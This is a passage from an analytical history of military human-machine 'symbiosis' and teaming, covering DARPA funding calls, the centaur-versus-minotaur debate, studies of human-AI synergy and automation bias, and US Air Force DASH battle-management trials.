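Symbiosis stopped being a DARPA research area in October 2020, when a new call for proposals replaced the one from 2018. DARPA had extended the 2018 call by more than a year, to 28 October 2020, according to *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2018), a page on the contract-tracking site HigherGov. HigherGov's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2020) shows that the new call came out the day before that deadline. The trade news site ExecutiveBiz listed the new call's four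 research areas as proficient AI, cyber operations, confidence in the information domain, and resilient systems.

The new research areas kept a little of the old one. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2021) lists "human-system partnering" as one theme of proficient AI, and the office wanted systems that would engage with people effectively and in a "non-obtrusive" way. This ambition differs from that of 2016, because a good colleague is sometimes obtrusive, for instance when objecting to a bad plan.

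DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), the call issued that November, again has four areas, none called symbiosis. It comes closest in its definition of trustworthy AI, which should be competent, behave ethically and "interact appropriately with humans". In May 2026 DARPA (2026) restored the name Licklider had chosen for the office, the Information Processing Techniques Office. The announcement praises the old office's work on computing and communication but does not mention symbiosis. The first call under the restored name, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), covers AI, security and very large systems such as power grids. It also raises a new concern, that machines' actions may be misaligned with human interests.

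DARPA never explained in these calls why it dropped the heading. AI may have become the more useful label. "Proficient AI" could equally well cover almost everything the office wanted from a partner in 2016, such as understanding speech and learning from experience.

DARPA, meanwhile, kept using the word "symbiosis" in its budget. Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024) found that human-machine interaction, "or 'symbiosis,' as DARPA calls it", was a big theme of the AI programmes getting new or increased money. Forecast International found the project still listed in the fiscal 2026 request, by which time it had moved into a larger programme. Some of the work summarised in HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* fits the name, such as software that models what another mind believes. Other work, such as detecting money laundering and forecasting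 supply chain problems, would fit just as well under any other AI heading.

Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, one of the programmes in the 2026 project, combines first-wave rules with second-wave learning. DARPA hoped the combination would cope better with unfamiliar situations and give evidence that people could rely on it. Forecast International argues that DARPA would not need such a programme if AI were already a secure partner. This is a fair reading of the call for proposals, but the call dates from 2022 and describes the learning systems of that time.

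The term has nearly disappeared from DARPA's calls, but the agency's Strategic Technology Office still includes "Human-machine symbiosis" in a long list of topics of interest. The office lists human-machine teaming separately and does not explain the difference.

### Australian and Chinese versions

Researchers outside DARPA also revived the idea. In 2016 Hussein Abbass, of the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy, published *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* with four colleagues. They define cognitive-cyber symbiosis as a kind of cloud that uses people and machines to make decisions. Each node in this network is either a computer or a person, whom they treat for this purpose as a computational machine.

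Suppose a patrol reports an unknown vehicle. In Licklider's version of symbiosis, one officer and one computer would work through the report together. In the network, the question might go to an image classifier, then to an analyst who knows the region, then to a route planner, and no single person would need to follow it from beginning to end. This could use each person's knowledge better, but it could also leave nobody with a grasp of the whole decision, which fits poorly with the idea of symbiosis.

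Abbass and colleagues pair this idea with trusted autonomy, the study of how two entities, each a person or a machine, interact when both have some autonomy. The definition therefore includes the question of how far the machine should trust the person, which is missing from DARPA's calls. For example, a planning tool that accepts every figure an exhausted officer types in trusts the officer too much. The paper describes open challenges and proposes what to study, but it does not show that such a network makes better decisions than an ordinary staff.

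In China the nearest term is "hybrid-augmented intelligence". The State Council made it a research priority in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017. The plan also calls for AI to support military command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. But it covers the whole economy and doesn't describe how an officer and a machine would share a decision, so it is weak evidence of how the Chinese armed forces understand the idea.

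*Hybrid-Augmented Intelligence* (2017), by Zheng Nanning and colleagues, shows how broad the Chinese term is. In one form, a person stays in the loop and corrects the machine when its confidence is low. In the other, engineers build a model of human thinking into the machine, which makes it "hybrid" even if no person is present. An American reader who translates the phrase as "symbiosis" could easily think that a plan to build human-like machines is a plan to keep people involved.

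### People as components

Historians and sociologists have objected to the whole tradition, starting with SAGE. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards argued that Cold War planners came to picture the world as a closed system that computers could watch and control. In such a system, a person is only one more part that receives signals and sends them on. Psychologists described the mind in similar terms. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, cite Edwards for the argument that cognitive psychology "reconstructed both humans and animals as cybernetic machines and digital computers".

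Edwards's criticism applies to the research Licklider came from, since wartime studies of how crews hear speech through noise treated the listener as part of a communication channel. The nodes in cognitive-cyber symbiosis are a later example. Another is a change that Widder and colleagues noticed in a Pentagon fellowship for university researchers. In 2016, its neuroscience topic included connecting brains to machines to help soldiers recover from head injuries, but in later years the purpose was to integrate soldiers with AI systems.

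Describing people as components does no harm by itself. To predict how a Patriot battery will perform, an engineer has to estimate how quickly the crew reacts and how often it errs. But a description limited to speed and error rate leaves out what the person is there for, such as an officer's ability to object that the rules of engagement make no sense. "Colleague" and "partner" are attractive words partly because they suggest this ability, which is missing from the list of capabilities in DARPA's 2016 call.

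The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument from observation. In the 1980s, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan of what users would do, but it could detect only a few things, such as which button someone had pressed, and not the puzzled conversation between two people standing in front of it. When they pressed a button for a reason outside the plan, the system treated the press as the next step and gave instructions for the wrong situation. Suchman concluded in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people use plans as they go along, adjusting them to circumstances, and that plans don't determine what people do.

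This is a problem for close coupling, because two partners can adapt to each other only if each has some access to what the other is responding to. Software that can discuss a plan in ordinary language has far more access than the photocopier had, but it still has no access to the conversation in the corridor unless somebody mentions it.

Suchman later turned to military intelligence, arguing in *Imaginaries of Omniscience* (2023) that Pentagon programmes treat the ambiguity of events on the ground as noise, from which enough sensors and computing could extract a clear signal. Widder and colleagues give an example from 2010, when DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that would report actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what came next. In DARPA's illustration, a boy walks towards a soldier with an object, and the camera predicts that he will hand it over. Widder and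 colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might shoot the boy. The camera could label the action accurately and still omit what matters about it.

### "One small problem"

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman tried to examine Pentagon research funding as a whole. They started with 46,175 funding calls that US agencies had posted in a public database between late 2007 and late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from the Defense Department. They kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents. They used software to search the text, group calls that recur from year to year, and sort passages by topic. This helped them find documents worth reading closely, but they did not count how often each idea appears, and they describe the results as indicative.

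Critics repeatedly found what they call the "one small problem" caveat in three recurring programmes of basic research. The writer of a call for proposals praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and asks for research to close the gap. This defends the earlier investment and steers the next one towards battlefield use. The writer of a 2021 call, for instance, praises reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for its "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go, but doubts whether it applies to practical problems.

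Widder and colleagues also show that framings change over time. Control theory was prominent in one programme in the late 2000s, network science replaced it around 2012, and AI had become the most prominent by 2024. Symbiosis's four years as a heading seem fairly ordinary by comparison. A framing can also change the research question. In successive versions of a 2013 call for social science, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", which is the name of an algorithm. People form beliefs for many reasons, and a researcher who answers the later version is likely to study only those that fit the mathematics.

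The caveat is less significant than it first appears, because anyone who asks for research money has to explain why earlier work was worth doing and what remains to be done. A call for cancer research would follow the same pattern. Showing that the pattern is specific to the military would require comparing defence calls with civilian ones. Widder and colleagues could have made this comparison using the nearly 37,000 calls from other agencies that they set aside, but they did not.

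Some of their own examples also go against the pattern and show that officials were not simply following fashion. Defence calls from 2017 and 2018 criticised the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls ruled it out. In a 2022 call, social science programme managers conceded that a quantitative method is not necessarily an objective one, a more careful view than DARPA's office had taken of machines in 2016.

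### Does talk of partnership lead to more automation?

The most serious criticism, from Widder and colleagues, concerns human-machine teaming. They searched DARPA's documents for "AI", got 101 results from 2010 to 2023, and read those that mentioned battlefield use. They argue that talk of teaming reassures the public that people will stay in control of weapons. But a machine has to be fairly autonomous before it can act as a teammate, they say, so every step towards teaming becomes a reason to automate more.

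The critics' best evidence is the 2022 call for the programme that combines rules with learning. DARPA wanted autonomous systems that soldiers could trust with tasks that nobody had fully specified. It listed the expected benefits as faster operations, less mental effort for supervisors, and a greater distance between soldiers and danger. Supervising takes effort because it involves checking. In the call, DARPA did not distinguish between effort that falls because the system explains itself well, which improves supervision, and effort that falls because the supervisor has stopped looking, which reduces it.

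Widder and colleagues discuss only four calls under the heading of teaming, and neither of the two symbiosis calls is among them. Those two calls and their budget are therefore a fairly independent check on the argument, and they support part of it. DARPA put "higher degrees of autonomy" under the symbiosis heading in 2018, and it put programmes for reducing human involvement in a project named after partnership. However, those programmes dealt with databases, software approval and vetting, and none would have fired a weapon.

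DARPA's smart camera of 2010 was supposed to watch and interpret by itself. In 2022, DARPA asked for a system that would do similar work with a human analyst teaching it new concepts along the way. Widder and colleagues read this as an admission that the earlier approach had limits. If they are right, DARPA was using the language of partnership while bringing humans back into a task it had hoped to automate. But an analyst who teaches the machine well may also make it easier to do without analysts later.

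Showing that teaming language causes automation would require tracing decisions, for example to find out whether a weapon passed a review because its developers called it a teammate, when it would have failed under the name "automated". Calls for proposals can't provide this evidence because they record what officials hoped to buy, and much of what DARPA hopes for never works.

Defenders of military funding make other arguments too. The Pentagon's basic research office quotes Vannevar Bush, who organised American science in the Second World War, on how practical applications come from basic research. The history of symbiosis is a good example. Licklider funded time-sharing and his office later started the ARPANET, and civilians gained more from both than commanders did. Universities also set conditions on funding. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense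 Department, requires by default that researchers be free to publish. Research on explanation or safety may also make weapons less dangerous if the armed forces are going to buy them anyway.

Widder and two colleagues anticipate some of this. They quote a fellowship that offers money for "blue sky" research but asks that it relate to national security. Applicants must therefore start thinking about military uses before they write their applications, whether or not anyone builds anything. This part of the argument holds even if calls for proposals are only aspirations, because applicants respond to those aspirations. It doesn't follow that the research is harmful, and one of the three, Sireesh Gururaja, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work.

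They suggest studying the contracts the Pentagon awarded as well as the calls. For DARPA's symbiosis area, that would mean finding out who answered the 2016 and 2018 calls, what they delivered, and whether any of it reached a command post.

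## Whether the human or the machine leads the pair, 2014–2023

While DARPA was funding symbiosis as a research area, the Pentagon's leaders made human-machine cooperation part of defence policy. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset strategy. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a way to make up for an opponent's larger forces without matching them in number. The first offset relied on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second on precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. By 2014 Russia and China were building up their own guided weapons, and the deputy secretary, Robert Work, looked for the next advantage in AI.

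A year later Work called human-machine collaboration and combat teaming the strategy's "big idea", according to the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015). He listed five building blocks:

- machines that learn, for cyberattacks and missiles too fast for people to answer
- collaboration, in which a machine helps a person decide
- wearable electronics and software for individual soldiers
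- combat teaming between crewed and uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons

Collaboration is the closest of these to symbiosis, and in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) promised new levels of "man-machine symbiosis on the battlefield". His example was the F-35 fighter, whose computer merges data from many sensors and displays the result on the pilot's helmet. The computer simplifies the information for the pilot, who makes the decisions, but neither adapts much to the other.

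Work wanted only people to decide on lethal force, except in defence against attacks at machine speed. He also made a political argument for collaboration, reasoning that authoritarian governments would try to automate everything because they distrust their own people, while the United States would gain more by helping its people decide. He presented this as a hypothesis, and expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test the strategy. He cited chess as evidence that people and machines do better together.

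### Two amateurs and three computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov tried a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. He wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he hoped to produce "the highest level of chess ever played". These human-computer teams became known as centaurs, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body.

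In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with computers. The chess supercomputer Hydra was among the favourites, but both Hydra machines went out in the main section, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two amateurs, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), won using three computers, a result that ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported as a shock.

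The standard rating formula shows how weak they were as players:

expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

Without computers, Cramton would expect to score about one point in 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500, which is 815 points above his own rating. He and Stephen can't have won by knowing more about chess than the grandmasters did.

People drew different lessons from the tournament. When four players remained, ChessBase tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer, but the amateurs won the tournament. Kasparov decided that the method of working with the computers had mattered most. In his formula, which Collins repeats in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a weak player with a machine and a better process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process. By 2015, a popular version of the lesson left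 out the process. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) reported that Jason Matheny, who directed the American intelligence agencies' research arm, described a "popular theory" that a mediocre player with a mediocre program can beat any grandmaster and any computer.

One tournament is too little evidence for a theory that broad. The amateurs' three computers did not compete without them, so the result does not show how much the two men added. The grandmasters who lost also had computers, so most mixed teams failed to do what Work hoped officers would do.

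Later tournaments in the same series made the human contribution look smaller. In April 2006 a team driven by Hydra won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported that at the third, three copies of the program Rybka, playing without human help, finished the main stage level on points with a grandmaster who had a computer, though all three went out in the tie-breaks. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone won the main stage of the sixth, which had 112 entrants (ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). That was only a qualifying stage, so it doesn't prove that machines had overtaken centaurs for good. Eight years later, Work told the 2005 story twice in five weeks as evidence for a strategy, without mentioning anything that had happened since.

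### Scharre's centaur

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made the chess analogy explicit in November 2015, writing in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* that mixed teams "are the best in chess and they will be the best in combat". In 2016 he developed this into an argument for "centaur warfighting", which he set out in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* and elsewhere.

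Scharre argued that machines are precise, reliable and fast but brittle, because they can't step outside their instructions when circumstances change. People are slower and less consistent but can recognise that an order makes no sense. A team of both should therefore do better than either alone. He distinguished three roles for the person: the essential operator does something the weapon can't work without, the moral agent judges whether an attack is justified, and the fail-safe stops the weapon when something goes wrong.

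His example of all three comes from the Kosovo war. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a missile at a suspected radar in Serbia, and the weapons officer steered it using video from a camera in the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field.

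Scharre argued that a machine could take over operating a weapon and leave the person as moral agent and fail-safe. His model was C-RAM, a gun system that protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Radars detect and track an incoming round. The computer marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone and aims the gun. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot.

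### What the operator can add in seconds

A mortar round fired from three kilometres away at an angle of 45 degrees is in the air for about 25 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Finding the round by radar and hitting it with the gun take up some of that time, and the operator has only the rest. Nine seconds were enough for the officer over Serbia because the camera showed something new and the question was simple. A C-RAM operator has a harder job if the display shows only what the computer has already concluded. Scharre also thought the computer made one of the two checks, the one for friendly aircraft, more reliably than a person could.

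Suppose that C-RAM would wrongly fire at a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 engagements, and that an operator catches half of these mistakes but hesitates too long over 1 per cent of real rockets. Over 20,000 engagements, the operator would save one aircraft and let about 200 rockets through. That could still be worthwhile, since an aircraft may carry dozens of people and many rockets land on empty ground. An operator who approved everything would have no effect on either number. Real figures would have to come from exercises in which instructors mix friendly aircraft in with the targets and count how many the operators catch.

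Scharre's better argument for the operator is that a person who misses the first mistake can still prevent the next. He compared the operator to a circuit breaker in a stock exchange, which stops one failure from causing another. After the Patriot shootdowns, people could halt the system, whereas a fully autonomous battery with the same fault might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. But someone has to notice the mistake in time to act before the next launch, which is much easier when rounds arrive one at a time than in a heavy barrage.

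Scharre acknowledged in a footnote that in chess games where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He expected that time limit to lengthen as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. He compared fast chess to defence against large missile attacks, for which at least 30 countries already had weapons that could fire without waiting for a person. The footnote nearly undoes the chess argument in the main text, because it implies that the centaur's advantage is temporary.

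Others have tried to guarantee operators time to decide, or to make less depend on that time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. The rule would exempt time-critical defences, so it would not help the operators who have the least time. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, noted that people at the trigger also make mistakes, and found that moving decisions earlier, into planning, had protected civilians more successfully. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, likewise emphasises the people who set a mission's limits. By this reasoning, an officer who closes a sector of sky to friendly helicopters before an attack may prevent more C-RAM accidents than the operator with the button.

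### Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur

Scharre assumed that the person would lead the team. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) replied in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that AI would often lead instead. They named such teams after the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. They also started from the complementary abilities of humans and machines, but assigned those abilities differently.

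Chess and mathematics proved easier to automate than seeing and moving, the reverse of what early AI researchers expected. A machine can beat a world chess champion but struggles to find a coffee cup in an unfamiliar office. Sparrow and Henschke inferred that it would often be easier to replace the people who make decisions than the people who carry, load and repair things. In an artillery battery, for example, software could choose the targets while soldiers towed the guns through mud and loaded the shells.

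Drones, which do the physical work while people decide, seem to contradict this, but the air has few obstacles and a drone doesn't have to pick anything up. Soldiers clearing a building have to climb stairs, open doors and judge what will bear their weight. Even a ship needs people to load its weapons and service its engines, though a computer could choose its route and targets. Sparrow and Henschke concluded that success in the air had misled military planners about other kinds of warfare.

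Their examples of minotaurs, pairs in which the machine directs the human, came from civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software stores goods where workers can collect them fastest, then tells workers through a handheld device what to fetch and where to find it. Workers couldn't find the goods without the software. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes set by software, which also monitors their speed and may penalise them automatically.

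These examples show that people will work under a machine's direction, but a warehouse is an unusually easy place for software to direct them. The company knows where everything is because its own system put it there. In war, the enemy hides its forces and tries to feed the software false information. Sparrow and Henschke recognized part of this difficulty when they wrote that an AI general would depend on simulations accurate enough to learn from.

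Finally, they argue that if fighting becomes too fast for people to weigh each decision, an army that lets machines choose targets may defeat one that doesn't. Software with a view of the whole battlefield might also stop soldiers from shooting at their own side. Overruling it would then put comrades at risk, so its advice would come to feel like an order. A commander with a duty to protect the troops and a just cause to win would have moral reasons to accept the machine's direction.

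Sparrow and Henschke took the objections seriously. One draws on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. On this view, a machine that sends soldiers to their deaths can't respect them as people. But human generals also send soldiers to their deaths, so anyone making the objection needs to explain why a machine is worse. In a podcast about the paper, Sparrow suggested that a machine can produce reasons for an order but isn't committed to them as a person is. He and Henschke did not resolve the conflict between respecting persons and getting better results.

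The argument from speed also supports minotaurs less than it seems to. Where fighting is fast, as with C-RAM, a machine usually does the physical work too. Sparrow and Henschke suspected that C-RAM was really a minotaur, because its operator would rarely contradict it. But the gun is the body of that system, and the operator only has a veto. Rare disagreement is also poor evidence of who is in charge, since an alert operator and an inattentive one would both approve every shot in a month when the computer made no mistakes.

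### Scharre's answer

Scharre and Sparrow (2023) discussed the paper on a US Army War College podcast. Scharre called it "great" and the image "compelling", and agreed that software was advancing faster at office work than robots were at emptying bins. He also dropped the chess example, saying that mixed teams had once been the best players but that now the human "just gets in the way". He described Kasparov's newer idea of the person as a shepherd who picks the right AI for each job and leaves it to work.

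Scharre answered that people can still choose how to use the technology. For some tasks only accuracy matters, and whichever performs better, human or machine, should do them. Other tasks may belong to people even if machines could do them better, such as decisions about the use of force, which he considered the essence of the military profession. He also doubted that armed forces would change as quickly as the minotaur argument suggested. They might welcome a machine that reacts fast but hesitate to use one whose strange plan works for reasons nobody understands.

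Sparrow replied that competition limits the choice, because a country that fears its enemy has handed command to AI may feel forced to do the same. But he had also seen the reluctance Scharre described. When he asked people who said machines would outperform humans whether they would build submarines with no space for a crew, few said they would. Sparrow himself would not accept letting a machine decide to start a war.

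In 2016 Scharre argued that a human-machine team performs better with a person in charge. By 2023 he was mainly arguing that a person should be in charge of certain decisions whether or not the team performs better. An experiment could refute the earlier claim, as results in chess did for that game. The later claim is moral and political, and it needs a reason why people should make these decisions, which Scharre only sketched.

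### The two predictions in 2026

By 2026 language models were being used in military operations. ARI cites press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in its raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro and that the company's AI had a part in the campaign against Iran. The US Air Force has also tested AI planning. These uses fit Sparrow and Henschke's view that AI is better at the thinking in war than robots are at the physical work, but they do not show that a model directed anyone.

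Planning also consists of several tasks. On the MA-Bench test, models were much better at finding facts stated in a document than at identifying what a commander still needs to know. An officer who follows such a model's plan without asking what is missing would be in a minotaur, a team led by the machine, with a leader that is poor at spotting missing information. This weakness may not last, and Scharre originally gave no reason why the officer should stay in charge once it is gone.

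Ground robots have developed more slowly. In 2015 Work said "shame on us" if the first one through a breach in ten years was not a robot. The ten years ended in November 2025, and soldiers still do most of that work. But a robot does not need to think for itself if someone drives it remotely, and Ukrainian forces use remote-controlled vehicles to carry supplies and wounded soldiers. Sparrow and Henschke compared what AI and robots can do without help, whereas a remote-controlled vehicle combines a human head with a machine body, as long as the enemy does not jam the link. Small drones also do much of the attacking in Ukraine, so the air is a larger exception to their argument than it was when they wrote.

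Neither term describes armed forces as a whole. Sparrow and Henschke accepted that a squad directed by an AI, a minotaur, might serve under a human officer and so be part of a larger centaur. Army writers have adopted both terms. At the Modern War Institute, *Strategic Centaurs* recommends the centaur for strategic planning, and *Neocentaur* repeats the claim that AI is better at the thinking in war than at the physical work.

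### Ability and command

Complementary abilities do not determine whether the human or the machine leads. An Amazon worker and the warehouse software together fill orders that neither could fill alone, yet the software gives the instructions. Licklider's division of labour put people in charge because he gave them the job of setting goals, and he did so only for "the early years".

Armies have never assigned command by skill alone. A general may fly worse than any pilot in the force and still decide where the pilots go, because the general has legal authority and answers for the result. In the example of the three strike plans, the software might become better than the major at predicting which strike would stop the launchers, but the commander could still decide that the risk to the village was too great. If that decision lowered the plan's military score, it would count against the human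 side in a test of synergy, even if it was right.

A commander who sees only the software's preferred plan and has a minute to approve it has formal authority but little chance to use it. To stay in control, the commander would need time and information from a source other than the software, and both are hard to get in a fast war.

The balance of abilities between people and machines also shifts faster than armed forces rewrite their doctrine. Kasparov, in the book that Collins discusses, called the period when people and machines could compete at chess "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". War has no fixed rules or agreed score, so the equivalent period in war may last much longer. Handing over command might also be hard to reverse. Sparrow pointed out that an army could plan to bring back its human generals if the enemy's machines began to win, but generals who had stopped fighting real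 wars might no longer know how to fight them.

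## Tests of whether people and AI do better together, 2020–2026

Synergy is how much better a person and an AI score together than the better of the two scores alone. Measuring it requires testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Nobody measured the centaur chess teams of 2005 this way, and many studies of AI also leave out the AI's own score. They compare the pair only with the person, and researchers call the difference human augmentation. This measure is sensible where the law requires a person to decide, since nobody could use the AI alone there. Elsewhere it can hide negative synergy, because a pair can outscore the person and still do worse than the AI alone.

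### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 in 74 papers, selected from 5,126. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2024, and MIT Sloan (2024) called it the first large-scale analysis of the question.

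The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, errors and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. On average, pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above the person alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average pair would beat about 74 per cent of people working alone, but only about 41 per cent of the better members' scores.

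The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or a picture, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in, which the person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person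 then chose between the two answers.

Which member of the pair was stronger mattered even more. One experiment used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent, a synergy of minus four points. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent, a synergy of nine points.

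In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A simpler possibility is that a strong AI leaves the person fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to replace a good answer with a worse one. An experimenter could test these explanations by recording every time the person overruled the AI and whether the change helped.

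Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it state its confidence, made no significant difference to how well human-AI pairs did. This is discouraging for DARPA's Explainable AI programme, though the programme's own reviewers had found that explanations help mainly when the AI is wrong or the case is unusual, and an average over all cases could hide that benefit.

There are good reasons not to apply the overall figure directly to a military staff. Almost all of the variation in the results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the analysis explains only some of it. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, which has to beat whichever of the person or the AI scored higher. When the two are about equally good, that higher score is partly luck. This bias can't explain the gains where the person was stronger, since it applies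 there too.

More fundamentally, the analysis excludes any task that a person or an AI can't do alone, because there would be no solo score to compare with the joint one. Licklider hoped symbiosis would help with such work, including problems nobody had yet formulated. The analysis also provides little evidence about dividing a task in advance, as Fitts's list recommends, because only three of the experiments did so. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.87, is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

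### Pooling answers and working in teams

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate today's language models. In a January 2026 review of the field, Tong still describes losses on judgement tasks and gains in creating content, but he summarises earlier evidence and does not report a new test.

A newer medical study got better results without requiring doctors or AI to overrule each other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were significantly more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because people and AI made systematically different mistakes.

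Advisers who make different mistakes can correct one another. Suppose three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is right 70 per cent of the time if all three fail on the same cases, but 78 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. Adding an AI to a group of doctors with similar training is one way to make the group's mistakes less alike.

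This is the best evidence that people and machines have complementary abilities, but it does not support close coupling, since pooling answers requires no conversation. A military staff could try the same method on questions with a short list of possible answers, such as what kind of vehicle is in a photograph. Two strike plans are harder to combine, because half of one and half of the other may not make a workable plan.

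Studies of teams performing a task together are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues report that all-human teams often operate drones better than teams with an AI member, because people coordinate better with one another. In another set of experiments on simulated emergency response, teams with an AI were more aware of the situation, but all-human teams were better at thinking together. One difficulty is that AI can't easily read people's unspoken cues.

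### Who trusts the machine too much?

The Air Force had asked for advice on such problems before it began its own trials. In 2022 a US National Academies committee chaired by Mica Endsley reviewed the research for the Air Force Research Laboratory in *Human-AI Teaming*. The committee expected AI to remain inadequate on its own in many complex and unfamiliar situations for the foreseeable future, so people would have to manage it carefully. An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kaber had shown that this is hard when the automation usually works.

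Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied which people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In an experiment published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

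The task resembles the one Patriot crews faced in 2003, but the participants were members of the public in no danger. Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' knowledge of AI rather than assigning it at random, so the pattern does not prove that a short course would make officers more credulous. Still, the pattern is a good reason to test officers before and after such a course, because teaching them a little about AI could plausibly do harm.

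### The Air Force's first two sprints

In April 2025 the Air Force started a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a battle, work through simulated fights while programmers from several companies write software to help them. The Air Force has broken command and control down into 52 decisions (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025), and each 2025 sprint dealt with one.

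DASH-1 tested software for working out what a crew could do about something it had found, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a military team wrote the software. The crews first fought a simulated battle without it, then faced similar problems with it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own press article, reports that people and software together took one-seventh as long to decide, on average, as the crews had alone. The software produced three times as many valid answers as the crews had alone, with about the same error rate.

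The decision time measures the pair's performance, but only its speed. It may also overstate the software's benefit, because the crews did the unaided run first and had practised by the time they used the software. Giving half the crews the software in the first run would remove this problem.

In July 2025, DASH-2 moved on to choosing the best available weapon for a target. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). After two weeks of development, it was about as accurate as those people. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and one correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

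Claims about the software's speed depend on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, told DefenseScoop that it made recommendations sixteen times as fast as people. Major General Robert Claude said that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI had produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 120 times as fast for the whole set, or 400 times per plan, the figure given in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). All these figures leave out the time an officer needs to check the options produced.

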